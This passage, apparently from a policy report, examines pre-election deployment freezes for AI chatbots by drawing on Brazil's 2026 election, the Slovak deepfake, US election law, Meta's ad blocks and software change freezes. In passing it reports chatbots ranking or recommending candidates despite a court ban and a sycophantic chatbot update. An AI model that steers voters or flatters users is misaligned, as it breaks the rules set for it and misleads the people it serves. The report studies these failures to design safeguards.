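| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Chatbots ranked candidates more often after the court banned the practice. The figures are rough, because each chatbot answered only about a dozen questions and a single answer could move its score by eight or nine points. The institute also counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, whatever the basis, because no court had yet interpreted the rule. In May, for example, Claude declined to say who was best and then summarised the polls, starting with the leader, which many people would call a neutral answer.

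Meta AI's change is too large to explain in this way. In March the chatbot blocked questions about the election in every test. In May every answer contained a list, table or ranking of candidates, and some quoted political posts from Instagram and Facebook. Meta had replaced the underlying Llama model with one from its Muse line in early April. The institute thought that this might explain the difference, in which case the safeguard was lost in an ordinary product launch.

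The launch came six months before the vote, so a short freeze in October would not have stopped it. Such a freeze would have prevented a similar launch in the last week, when researchers would have had little time to find the missing safeguard. They had time in April, but a later freeze would have made the safeguard harder to restore.

João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the same institute, told Courthouse News that complying with the court's rule could require structural changes, since developers would struggle to build a separate version of a model just for an election. That is true if the separate version needs its own weights. But Meta AI's behaviour in March shows that a company can block election questions, and it can do so with a filter or system prompt instead of a new model.

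New legal duties can also require developers to change their systems shortly before a vote. On 27 July the TSE issued *Portaria nº 463* (2026), which set terms and deadlines for companies' plans to comply with the election rules and listed generative AI among the services covered. A developer that had frozen its chatbot for the campaign might have had to change it to comply. Any freeze therefore needs an exception for changes required by law.

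### What happened around the October vote

Assessments of the chatbots in the last weeks of the campaign conflicted. On 2 September the court's advisory unit on disinformation told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026) disputed this, citing a study of eight chatbots. The chatbots got most election facts right but cast doubt on the voting machines, and the right prompt could get them to choose a candidate. An August study by the campaign group Eko also found that chatbots made factual errors and sometimes suggested candidates, according to Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. In September the research centre InternetLab reported that AI tools had reinforced distrust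 of the electoral system, according to Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*.

Two days before the first round on 4 October, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank, reported that chatbots avoided recommending a vote but named Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, stressed that this did not indicate a political preference. Lula was the sitting president, which may be enough to explain the order. Still, a rule against "prioritising" candidates could be read to cover the order of names, even though any answer that mentions two candidates has to name one of them first.

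These studies used different questions and definitions, so they cannot show whether the chatbots improved between May and October. At least some chatbots had stopped giving the blunt recommendations that AFP found in April.

The fact-checking organisation Lupa had analysed 920 AI-made election items by 2 October, of which 554 were deepfakes, and most lacked the required label (Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026)). By the eve of the 25 October runoff, its count since mid-August had reached 1,423, and 54% had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). These counts show that many people ignored the labelling rule. They don't show whether the silence worked, because neither total gives the number of items that appeared inside the 72-hour windows.

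The court also acted against individual accounts. On 21 October Nunes Marques, by then its president, suspended posts after Lula's campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles (Agência Brasil, *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula*, 2026). The court barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the runoff and set a fine of US$20,000 per post (Morales, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*, 2026). Such orders are faster and more precise than a general silence, but they give judges a great deal of power over political speech. Desideri argued that courts were already using the rules on AI and social media against journalists and news outlets (*Regras do TSE para IA e redes estão sendo aplicadas contra jornalistas*, 2026).

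*Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) describes deepfakes of journalists and AI avatars of fake analysts on both sides of the Brazilian election, which Lula won in a runoff. Technical errors at social media companies also temporarily hid some campaign material. A ban on late synthetic content does not prevent such errors, which are closer to the failures a deployment freeze addresses.

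### How silence can backfire

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a fake audio recording began to spread on social media. In it, the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation.

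The recording appeared during a 48-hour moratorium, when Slovak politicians are supposed to stop campaigning and news media are supposed to stop covering the election. The rule did not deter whoever made the audio, but it made the fake harder for news outlets to expose widely. Facebook's manipulated-media policy did not help much either, because it then covered video but not audio.

Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with about 23%. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the election, though some news coverage suggested it did. In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik warned against treating the deepfake as decisive and pointed to wider causes, including low public trust and politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

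Even if the recording changed few votes, it exposed a flaw in the moratorium, because the people most likely to obey it are those who could correct a lie. A strict deployment freeze would create a similar imbalance. People misusing an image or voice generator could keep trying new prompts until the polls closed, while its developer could not fix the filter that let those prompts through.

### Why US law resists these bans

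In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish James Mills, a Birmingham newspaper editor, for publishing an editorial on election day in 1962 that urged readers to vote for a new form of city government. Alabama law made it a crime to campaign on election day. The state argued that the law protected voters from last-minute charges that nobody could answer. Justice Hugo Black replied that people could still make such charges the day before, and the law would then punish anyone who answered them on election day.

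Limits on where people campaign have fared better in court than limits on when they campaign. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that banned campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place on election day. Tennessee could point to a long history of voter intimidation and fraud, and its law left people free to campaign everywhere else. No such boundary exists for a chatbot, because voters can use it at home or while queuing to vote.

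In 2024, California adopted a longer window for election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned the malicious distribution of certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block some of that content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. He also struck down AB 2655, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

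A voluntary freeze does not raise the same issue, because the First Amendment restricts the government and no law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to release an update. Either company could stop deployments for a month before an election without asking a court. Pressure from officials could change that. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A letter recommending safeguards, like the one Senator Warner sent in March, is probably lawful. A regulator's threat to punish a company unless it froze its chatbot would be harder to defend.

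It is less clear whether Congress or a state could order a freeze. Supporters could argue that, unlike the laws in *Mills* and the California case, a freeze regulates when a product changes, regardless of what the product says. Opponents could answer that a system prompt is a set of written instructions about what a chatbot should say, and that the state would be stopping a company from revising them during a campaign. Courts have not settled how far chatbot answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they did.

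### Limits on those who run elections

Rules about late changes to the voting system avoid most of these speech problems, because they bind public authorities. The rule covering the longest period comes from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002) says that the fundamental parts of election law should not be open to amendment less than a year before a vote. These include the electoral system itself, the membership of election commissions and constituency boundaries. Otherwise, governments could rewrite those rules to suit themselves after seeing the polls. The code is only a recommendation, and minor or technical rules can change closer to the vote. The commission has also said that nobody should use the principle to keep rules that fall short of democratic standards.

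Brazil's constitution has a similar one-year limit for laws that alter the electoral process. The TSE can issue instructions later than that, but only until 5 March of election year, so the court approved its AI rules on 2 March. Much can still change after such a deadline because judges keep interpreting the rules, as the September ruling on deepfakes shows.

A much later change came on the day of the runoff, when a Supreme Court judge, Cristiano Zanin, kept polling stations open for two extra hours because of public transport problems in several cities. Capoccia reports that Lula's and Bolsonaro's campaigns had both requested an extension, Bolsonaro's because of heavy rain. Electoral prosecutors argued that the legal hours should stand, but their objection arrived after the decision. Bolsonaro then refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the result. Judges on both courts ruled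 out an annulment, and Nunes Marques said the extension had not affected the outcome.

The extension may have let more people vote, but it also gave the loser a reason to dispute the result. A developer that repairs a chatbot on polling day faces a smaller version of the same problem. Even a good fix can look like interference if nobody knew in advance who could approve it and on what grounds.

The United Kingdom relies on a convention called the pre-election period, formerly known as purdah. Before the general election of 4 July 2024, it began on 25 May. Ministers remain in charge and essential work continues during this period, but under the guidance the government postpones new long-term decisions and major announcements unless delay would harm the national interest or waste public money.

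A court tested that exception in 2017. The government had been ordered to publish a draft plan for reducing illegal air pollution, and it asked to wait until after the June general election. ClientEarth, the environmental group that had brought the case, objected. The High Court refused the long delay because a convention could not override a legal duty and public health was at stake. It let the government wait only until just after the local elections in early May. The principle applies well to AI, since a pause in ordinary announcements is not a good reason to delay fixing a known danger.

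Under the US National Voter Registration Act of 1993, states must finish any systematic programme for removing ineligible voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the deadline was 5 August. After the deadline, states may still correct individual records and remove people who have died or ask to be removed. Where state law provides for it, they may also remove people because of a criminal conviction or a finding of mental incapacity.

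The distinction between systematic and individual changes reflects how errors spread. An official who wrongly removes one person from the roll cancels one registration, but a computer that matches the whole roll against a faulty list may cancel thousands, and some of those voters will find out only when they try to vote. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014) when it held that Florida had run its search for non-citizens too close to an election. AI developers could similarly distinguish correcting one polling address from rewriting a system prompt.

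### Purcell and the problem of frozen faults

The best-known US limit on late changes to voting rules is the Purcell principle, under which federal courts should ordinarily not change election rules shortly before a vote. It comes from the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Purcell v. Gonzalez*. That October, about a month before an election, an appeals court had blocked an Arizona law that required voters to show identification. The Supreme Court lifted the order, warning that court orders, especially conflicting ones, can confuse voters and keep them away from the polls, and that this risk grows as an election approaches.

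The Court has never said how long the window is. In January 2022 a lower court found that Alabama's new map of congressional districts probably violated the Voting Rights Act and ordered the state to draw another. The Supreme Court suspended that order in February by 5 votes to 4. The general election was nine months away, but postal voting in the primary would begin in about seven weeks. In December 2025 the Court also let Texas use a disputed map, partly because the primary campaign was already under way, although the general election was 11 months away.

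Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested an exception in the Alabama case. A late order might be acceptable if the challengers had a clear-cut case, would suffer irreparable harm without the order and had not unduly delayed bringing their claim. The change would also have to be feasible without significant cost, confusion or hardship.

The main criticism of Purcell is that it can leave an unlawful rule in force. Alabama held its 2022 election with the disputed map. In June 2023 the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that the map probably broke the law, but by then Alabama's representatives had been in office for five months, and the voters who had won the case had no remedy for the 2022 election.

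Critics also object that the principle restrains federal judges but not state legislatures. A legislature can therefore change the voting rules shortly before an election and then argue that it is too late for a court to intervene.

A 2024 dispute over Virginia's voter roll shows how late litigation can weaken even a clear statutory deadline. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. On 7 August, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered daily checks for non-citizens. A federal judge found that the state was making systematic removals inside the 90-day period, and on 25 October she ordered it to restore about 1,600 registrations. Virginia argued that its process was individual and that the order came too late. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 30 October, six days before the vote, with three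 justices dissenting. The majority gave no reasons, so it is unclear how much timing mattered. Eligible voters removed from the roll could still register on polling day, which limited the damage.

Purcell, applied strictly, restrains the courts that could undo a harmful change but leaves the legislature that made it free to act. A deployment freeze without exceptions could similarly lock in a fault introduced just before it began. Deadlines also encourage people to hurry, so engineers might release unfinished work just before the freeze starts. The Voter Registration Act addresses part of this problem by restricting the risky kind of change while still allowing individual corrections.

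## What social media platforms learned from pre-election windows

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has blocked new political advertisements in the last week of every US national election campaign since 2020. This calendar-based freeze applies to advertisers. In November 2022, Twitter delayed one of its own new features until the day after the midterms, which is closer to an AI developer delaying a deployment.

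### Meta's final-week rule

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), announced the first block in September 2020. He wrote that he generally favoured answering bad speech with more speech, but that in the last days of a campaign "there may not be enough time to contest new claims", as DIGIT quoted him. Meta (2026) gave the same reason in its plan for this year's midterms. The argument assumes only that opponents have less time to answer late advertisements, not that these are more often false. Similarly, people have less time before they vote to notice a fault in a chatbot update released in the last week of a campaign than in one released in August, even though the later update is no more likely to be faulty.

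In 2026, Meta's block on new political ads ran from just after midnight, Pacific time, on Tuesday 27 October until the end of polling day, 3 November. An ad could keep running if it had already been shown at least once. According to *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026), advertisers could still change the ad's bid, budget and end date. They could also pause and restart it, but they could not edit its content, placement or audience. Changing the audience would send the ad back to Meta's reviewers and stop it from running for the rest of the week, according to *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here's What to Know* (Greenwood, 2026).

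| Year | Final-week block | What advertisers could change | After polling day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 October – 3 November | Spending and audience | Pause on all political ads until March 2021, with a break for Georgia |
| 2022 | 1–8 November | Spending, end date, pausing | No extension planned |
| 2024 | 29 October – 5 November | Spending, end date, pausing | Block on new ads extended to 7 November |
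| 2026 | 27 October – 3 November | Spending, end date, pausing | No extension planned |

In 2022, Meta stopped advertisers from changing their audience. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said this was "to simplify the process from the last cycle" (Madhyamam, *During final week before US midterm elections, Meta to prohibit political ads*).

The one-impression rule is awkward to apply because Meta's systems can take 6 to 24 hours to record an impression. An ad that first appeared on the Monday might stop on the Tuesday until its impression was recorded. Shrimanker (2024), in *Upcoming 2024 Restriction Period for US ads*, told advertisers to submit their ads a week before the block began.

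The rule also lets an advertiser show an ad to a handful of people on Monday and to millions by Thursday by raising the budget. AI developers often use a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets a change first and the rest get it later if no fault appears. If a freeze copied Meta's rule, a developer could release an update to 1% of users the day before the window and to everyone else during it. A freeze therefore needs to cover expanding existing releases as well as starting new ones.

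### How one week became four months

After the final-week block in 2020, Facebook paused all political ads, old and new, from 4 November. It told advertisers to expect the pause to last about a week. On 11 November, with President Trump disputing the result, it told them to expect another month, according to Thorbecke (2020), in *Facebook extends temporary ban on all political ads*.

Georgia still had two runoffs on 5 January that would decide control of the Senate. Roll Call's *Social media ad ban hampers Georgia Senate runoff efforts* (2020) reported complaints from strategists in both parties that the Facebook and Google bans had cut candidates off from donors and supporters just as the races drew national attention. Facebook allowed ads aimed at Georgia voters from 16 December, so the candidates could use them for about three weeks of a nine-week campaign. It blocked political ads again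 on 6 January, the day rioters stormed the US Capitol, and lifted the ban on 4 March. Wagner's *Facebook to lift political ad ban* (2021) gives this sequence.

The 2024 extension was much shorter, ending on 7 November. On 4 November, the day before the vote, Meta told advertisers that the block on new ads would last until "later this week". Axios' *Scoop* said the aim was to prevent confusion while officials were still counting votes. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta's public notice didn't give an end date or a reason.

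Slow counting was a good reason to extend the block, but Meta could have planned for it. After 2020 it knew that a close presidential race might take days to settle, yet it published an end date and then dropped it the day before the block was due to end. An AI developer that ended its freeze on polling day would face the same pressure to extend it, and every extension would hold back more fixes.

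### The failures of 2020

On the first day of the block, Facebook's software switched off ads that satisfied the rule, including one that a campaign worker said had been running for more than a week. The next day, about half of the wrongly disabled ads from clients of one firm, DSPolitical, were still off, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Two Weeks That Will Define Campaigns' Relationship With Facebook*. Joe Biden's campaign said that Facebook had blocked thousands of its ads and cost it $500,000 in donations. The campaign also complained that it could not tell whether its opponents were getting an unfair advantage, according to *Biden campaign slams Facebook for cutting off its political ads* (Abril, 2020).

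Facebook replied that the problem affected both parties and only a small proportion of political ads, and that no employee had paused any of them. Research Live's *'Technical issues' affect Facebook political ads* explains that the software applied the rule by checking whether each ad was already in Facebook's public ad archive. It sometimes failed to find ads that were there, and then paused them or blocked edits that the rule allowed. Some advertisers had also misunderstood the instructions. On 1 November, two days before the vote, Facebook said it did not expect to fix the fault for certain ad formats until the window had closed.

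The freeze was therefore itself a late change, since Facebook had to enforce it with new software that it first applied to real campaigns a week before a presidential election. Freezing an AI system should be easier, because engineers mostly just have to avoid shipping changes. But a developer that enforces the freeze with an automatic lock should rehearse it in a quiet month and make sure it doesn't also block urgent repairs.

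The rule was also hard for outsiders to check, even though Facebook had justified the window partly as a chance for the public to scrutinise ads. Bolden (2020), writing for a Syracuse University project that tracked campaign ads, found political ads in the archive with start dates after the block had begun. They may well have been legitimate, because changing an old ad's budget or audience gave it a new start date. But researchers could not tell from the archive which ads had been edited this way and which broke the rule.

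### Election officials caught by the rule

Meta's definition of political advertising included ads from the government offices that run elections, so these offices could not buy new ads to correct false claims about voting in the last week before an election, when such claims spread quickly. Votebeat's *Facebook's political ad ban sweeps up election officials* reported the offices' objections before the 2022 midterms. The two main national associations of election administrators opposed the policy, and Votebeat found that Meta had never fully explained it.

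In August 2020, Tropical Storm Isaias cut power to more than a million Connecticut households shortly before a primary election. The state changed its absentee ballot rules in response, and social media became the most convenient way to tell voters. Facebook had no ad block before primaries, so the state could advertise the change. Gabe Rosenberg, a senior official in the state's election office, warned that the block would prevent such ads if a similar storm struck in November.

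Officials could still post without paying, but small offices often lack the staff and followers to reach many people that way. Meta's 2026 plan describes another channel, Voting Alerts, which state and local officials have used to send more than a billion notifications to Facebook users in their areas.

Meta could have exempted these offices from the start, since it had already exempted news organisations from a labelling rule after they complained. It only needed to check whether a government office had placed an ad, not whether the ad was true. AI developers will find it harder to separate corrections from other changes, because an edit that corrects a polling date may also change other answers.

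### Whether the window changed what voters saw or believed

In *Upcoming Restriction Period for US ads about social issues, elections, or politics*, Shrimanker (2022) wrote for Meta that the company's 2020 window had struck "the right balance" between letting campaigns speak and giving people time to examine their ads. The post includes no figures to support this.

Axios' *Facebook's pre-election restrictions didn't dent political ad reach* (2020) reported that the campaign group Global Witness found Americans saw more political ads on Facebook in the week when it blocked new ones than in the week before. Global Witness had taken three snapshots a day of Facebook's ad archive. The finding doesn't prove that the rule failed, because Facebook meant it to keep out new claims, not to reduce the number of ads people saw. But campaigns could prepare for the rule. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist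 at New York University, said the obvious strategy was to make all the ads in advance and have them running before the deadline (NYU's *Facebook ad ban is a bust as users saw more political ads* (2020)).

A team at Duke University studied the Facebook and Google restrictions using the companies' ad archives, campaign finance records and interviews with candidates and strategists. Duke Today's *The Digital Ban on Political Ads* (2021) reports that the team found little evidence that the restrictions had meaningfully reduced the impact of misinformation. The restrictions may have made the problem worse, because campaigns could not buy ads to answer false posts that cost nothing to publish. They probably hurt poorer campaigns more than rich ones, which could afford other ways to advertise. The team had no comparable election without restrictions, and it did not separate the effects of the final-week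 block from those of the much broader bans after the vote. Tech Policy Press pointed out that one member of the team, Matt Perault, had been a public policy director at Facebook.

Some advertisers escaped the rules by not declaring their ads as political. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) analysed 33.8 million ads from around the world. In the United States, they found at least 10,940 undeclared election ads that Facebook never detected, including a US senator's ads that ran during the ban after the vote, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

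The strongest evidence about voters' beliefs comes from an experiment reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). Meta staff took part, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, the team replaced every political ad in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other ads. For a separate group on Facebook, the team removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

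Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The team could rule out an effect on knowledge larger than 0.043 standard deviations, far smaller than the gap of 0.67 between participants with and without a college degree. One reason may be that campaigns mostly advertised to people who already agreed with them. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.

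Losing all political ads for six weeks changed so little that a one-week block on new ads probably had an even smaller effect on the average voter. But the experiment did not test the block, which applied to everyone in the study. Even participants who kept their political ads saw only those that had started before the deadline. An average can also hide rare harms, such as a false ad about one county's polling places that misleads thousands of people without changing any national figure.

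The results also don't carry over easily to chatbots. Participants glanced at these ads while scrolling, whereas the chatbot persuasion experiments involved conversations and found much larger shifts in opinion.

### Meta's own systems kept changing

Meta's pre-election window has never covered its own software, which caused trouble in the autumn of 2026. By June that year, AI language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes several errors during the campaigns in Brazil and the United States.

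In Brazil, Lula's campaign said that Meta's translation tool had turned a comment calling Flávio Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's ad account.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes on 17 October, during a day of action to encourage early voting. Ten days later, on the first day of the ad block, Instagram took down Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon's page for reaching Latino voters while her campaign was posting from a rally. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the page was back online early the next morning.

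Freezing Meta's moderation software as well would have helped only if recent changes had caused the errors, and nobody has shown that they did. If the faults were older, a freeze would have preserved them. The promised human review within two hours would help in either case, because it limits how long a mistake lasts.

### Twitter's paid check marks

Twitter used to give blue check marks free to politicians, journalists and other prominent people, which helped readers spot impostors. Soon after Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, he announced that any user could subscribe to get one. MPR News' *Twitter begins advertising a paid verification plan for $8 per month* (2022) reported that Twitter had not specified any proof of identity it would require beyond the $7.99 monthly payment. Musk had reportedly told staff to ship the feature by 7 November, the day before the midterms,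 or lose their jobs.

On Saturday 5 November, an update to Twitter's iPhone app previewed paid verification. An employee asked managers on the company's internal chat why Twitter was "making such a risky change" that could interfere with the election. A day later, a manager replied that the launch would move to 9 November. Engadget's *Twitter is reportedly holding off on paid verifications* reports the exchange, citing The New York Times.

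Impostors began buying check marks as soon as the feature launched. Fake accounts for the drug company Eli Lilly and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin posted false announcements, and both companies' share prices fell. Twitter suspended new subscriptions within days. Musk planned a relaunch for 29 November, then postponed it until there was "high confidence of stopping impersonation" (Mellor, 2022, *Elon Musk delays Twitter verification rollout indefinitely*).

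This is a good example for supporters of a freeze, because a two-day delay moved a real fault past the vote. Without the delay, an impostor could have posed as a candidate, a news agency or a county election office on polling day, with the same badge as the real one. Nobody can know how many would have tried, but the fakes that followed suggest that some would have.

The case is less informative about faults that nobody expects, because a Twitter employee and outside watchdog groups had seen the danger. A small trial, or a requirement to prove identity, could have caught the problem, and a condition-based delay would have protected Eli Lilly as well as voters. Musk adopted that kind of delay after the damage. Changes like the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which passed its tests, are harder cases.

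The delay also did not improve the feature, which launched on 9 November with the weakness staff had warned about. The new date was still too early to protect the whole election. Several states were still counting votes, news organisations did not call control of the House of Representatives until 16 November, and Georgia held another Senate runoff in December.

### Emergency measures that add change

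In autumn 2020, the platforms also deliberately made many late changes. Some added friction, meaning extra steps before sharing. From 20 October, Twitter prompted users who wanted to repost a tweet to add their own comment first. Facebook stopped recommending political groups. Both companies prepared labels for candidates who claimed victory too early, but they did not detail until the day before the vote which news organisations they would rely on to call the result.

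Twitter later reported that sharing fell by about 20% while the prompt was in place, but 45% of the added comments were a single word. The company had hoped the prompt would make people think more, but it mostly reduced sharing, and Twitter dropped it in December. Still, The New York Times' *On Election Day, Facebook and Twitter Did Better* argued that the two companies improved their election day performance by making their products worse. A complete freeze that autumn would have ruled out these measures.

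On polling day, Axios' *Tech platforms' last-minute election rule changes raise risks* argued that most of the new policies were untested in real events, and that platforms' late rules had a record of going wrong. Besides Facebook's ad block, it cited Twitter's policy on hacked material, which Twitter had used in October to restrict a New York Post article about Hunter Biden's laptop and lock the newspaper's account, before reversing itself. It also cited Facebook's failure to remove a militia's page under a week-old policy before a deadly shooting in Wisconsin.

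Axios chose these cases because they had failed, so they do not show how often late rules go wrong. But each rule required software or staff to sort many posts, pages or ads into allowed and forbidden ones, under pressure and with little practice. Turning off group recommendations required far less judgement. An AI developer could prepare a similarly simple measure for its chatbot, such as directing everyone who asks about polling places to an official website. It could test this in the summer and switch it on for the last week before the election.

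Platforms also have to decide when to switch such measures off. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, said in 2021 that the company had relaxed its safeguards too soon after the 2020 election, before the attack on the Capitol. Facebook replied that it had kept the measures it still needed through February, and that blaming the attack on the changes was wrong.

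## What software change freezes achieve

Meta restricts advertisers during its pre-election window. Like many other software companies, it also restricts its own engineers through change freezes, which halt non-critical changes to running systems during busy or sensitive periods. Change freezes are the closest existing practice to an AI deployment freeze, and a few companies have published figures on how well they work.

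### How a freeze runs

Large technology companies commonly freeze changes around Thanksgiving and between Christmas and New Year, according to *Code Freezes* (Orosz, 2023). They do so because an outage costs an online shop most when sales peak, and because fewer engineers are at work during the holidays to repair one. Only the first reason has a parallel in an election. An AI developer can bring staff together for polling day, as OpenAI did in 2026, so it may not need as strict a freeze as a company whose engineers are on holiday.

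GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, reserves a "hard" lock for times when staff are scarce or the platform is unstable, according to the *Change Management* page of its public handbook. The page points teams that are worried about stability during an event to a "soft" lock.

| Activity | Soft lock | Hard lock |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk infrastructure changes | Allowed | Blocked |
| Riskier infrastructure changes | Blocked, except in emergencies | Blocked |
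| New code for a small part of the system, as a trial | Allowed | Blocked |
| Most new code for all users | Allowed in coordination with the engineer on call | Blocked |
| Switching features on or off | Allowed, with a formal review of risky ones | Blocked |
| Changes needed to end a severe incident | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |

GitLab publishes the dates of its regular locks. A soft lock covers every weekend, and a hard lock runs from 20 December to 5 January. One team declares the lock, and release managers check the dates before telling the other engineers. GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025) names one employee responsible for that winter's lock. The company can also impose a lock at short notice. In April 2023 it stopped changes for five days while it investigated and took corrective action, according to GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2023).

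During a hard lock, a change counts as critical only if engineers need it to end an ongoing severe incident. The engineer on call and the incident manager must both approve it. Anyone seeking another kind of exception must justify it in writing, estimate its effect on revenue and get approval from a vice-president or a delegate. Amazon similarly requires a director's approval on "restricted" days and a vice-president's on "blocked" days, according to Orosz. An AI developer could copy this split, letting people on duty decide emergencies quickly and sending other requests to a senior manager. But it would need to judge importance by something other than revenue, because a wrong polling date in a chatbot's answer costs the company almost none.

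GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes software that halts deployments during a lock. The engineers who own a service can override it by changing one setting, although the rules still require approval. The override makes urgent repairs faster but depends on engineers following the rules. xAI blamed two of Grok's faults in 2025 on people who had bypassed its approval process, so an override for a chatbot's system prompt should at least alert other staff when someone uses it.

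A freeze also needs a rule for experiments. During holiday freezes, Microsoft lets experiments already running on its search engine Bing continue but does not start new ones, Orosz reports. AI developers also test changes on random groups of users. Under Bing's rule, some voters would still be using an experimental version of a chatbot on polling day.

When a freeze ends, the company has to release the changes it postponed. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, lets some large customers schedule their own freezes up to 60 days ahead. Atlassian's *Block visible changes for a period of time* explains that during a freeze the company holds back visible changes, such as a moved button, but still ships bug fixes and security updates. The postponed changes start arriving as soon as the freeze ends. An election office that builds a voter service on a chatbot might want the same option, which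 would protect that service without freezing the chatbot for everyone else.

### How often changes cause failures

In *Fail at Scale* (2015), the Facebook engineer Ben Maurer examined when the site's incidents happened. An incident was any breach of Facebook's internal reliability targets that set off an alert, and most were too minor for users to notice. Substantially fewer happened on weekends, although traffic stayed steady all week. The only two weeks without incidents in a six-month period were Christmas week and the week when employees were supposed to write reviews of their colleagues. Maurer suggested that the site was more reliable when engineers were too busy with other things to change it.

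The review week is better evidence than Christmas week because employees were presumably at work and people were using Facebook as usual. But two weeks is a tiny sample, and the article doesn't give the number of changes engineers made in any week. Both were natural lulls rather than freezes, so nobody had been rushing to meet a deadline. The article also doesn't cover the weeks that followed. If incidents rose then, the quiet periods only postponed them, though that might be enough for an election.

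Other companies' experience also points to change as a major cause of failure. Microsoft says changes are the main cause of reliability problems in its Azure cloud service, apart from small, common hardware failures. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that failed technology changes caused a quarter of the high-severity incidents at financial firms. A freeze that prevented all of those failures would still have left the other three-quarters of incidents. Changes that firms considered major were more than twice as likely as others to cause an incident, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*.

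Amazon's streaming service Prime Video has used blanket freezes to protect live broadcasts such as American football games. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of changes at Prime Video lead to an incident serious enough for a formal review. At that rate, a freeze holds back about 19 changes that wouldn't cause such an incident for every one that would.

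### Holding back only the riskiest changes

Meta has tried to reduce this waste by replacing blanket freezes with increasingly selective ones (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*). At first, the company blocked all changes during its most sensitive periods. Engineers objected that this stopped even changes to internal tools, which could not cause an outage for users.

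Meta then asked experts to list the parts of the code where a change was most likely to cause trouble. During a freeze, the company blocked, or "gated", any change to those parts. An engineer with a gated change could wait until the freeze ended or give a reason for releasing it sooner. An expert sometimes had to approve the early release.

Mockus and colleagues used past data to test how well the experts had chosen. The experts' list would have gated 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. That is only moderately better than chance, since gating the same number of changes at random would have caught about 27%.

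The researchers next built two statistical models. The first estimated the risk of each file and gated a change if any file it touched was too risky. The second estimated the risk of the change as a whole.

| Method | Changes gated | Outage-causing changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% | about 27% |
| Files chosen by experts | 27.3% | 38% |
| File-level model | 27.3% | 56% |
| Change-level model | 27.3% | 60.8% |

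Both models use logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a change causes an outage:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

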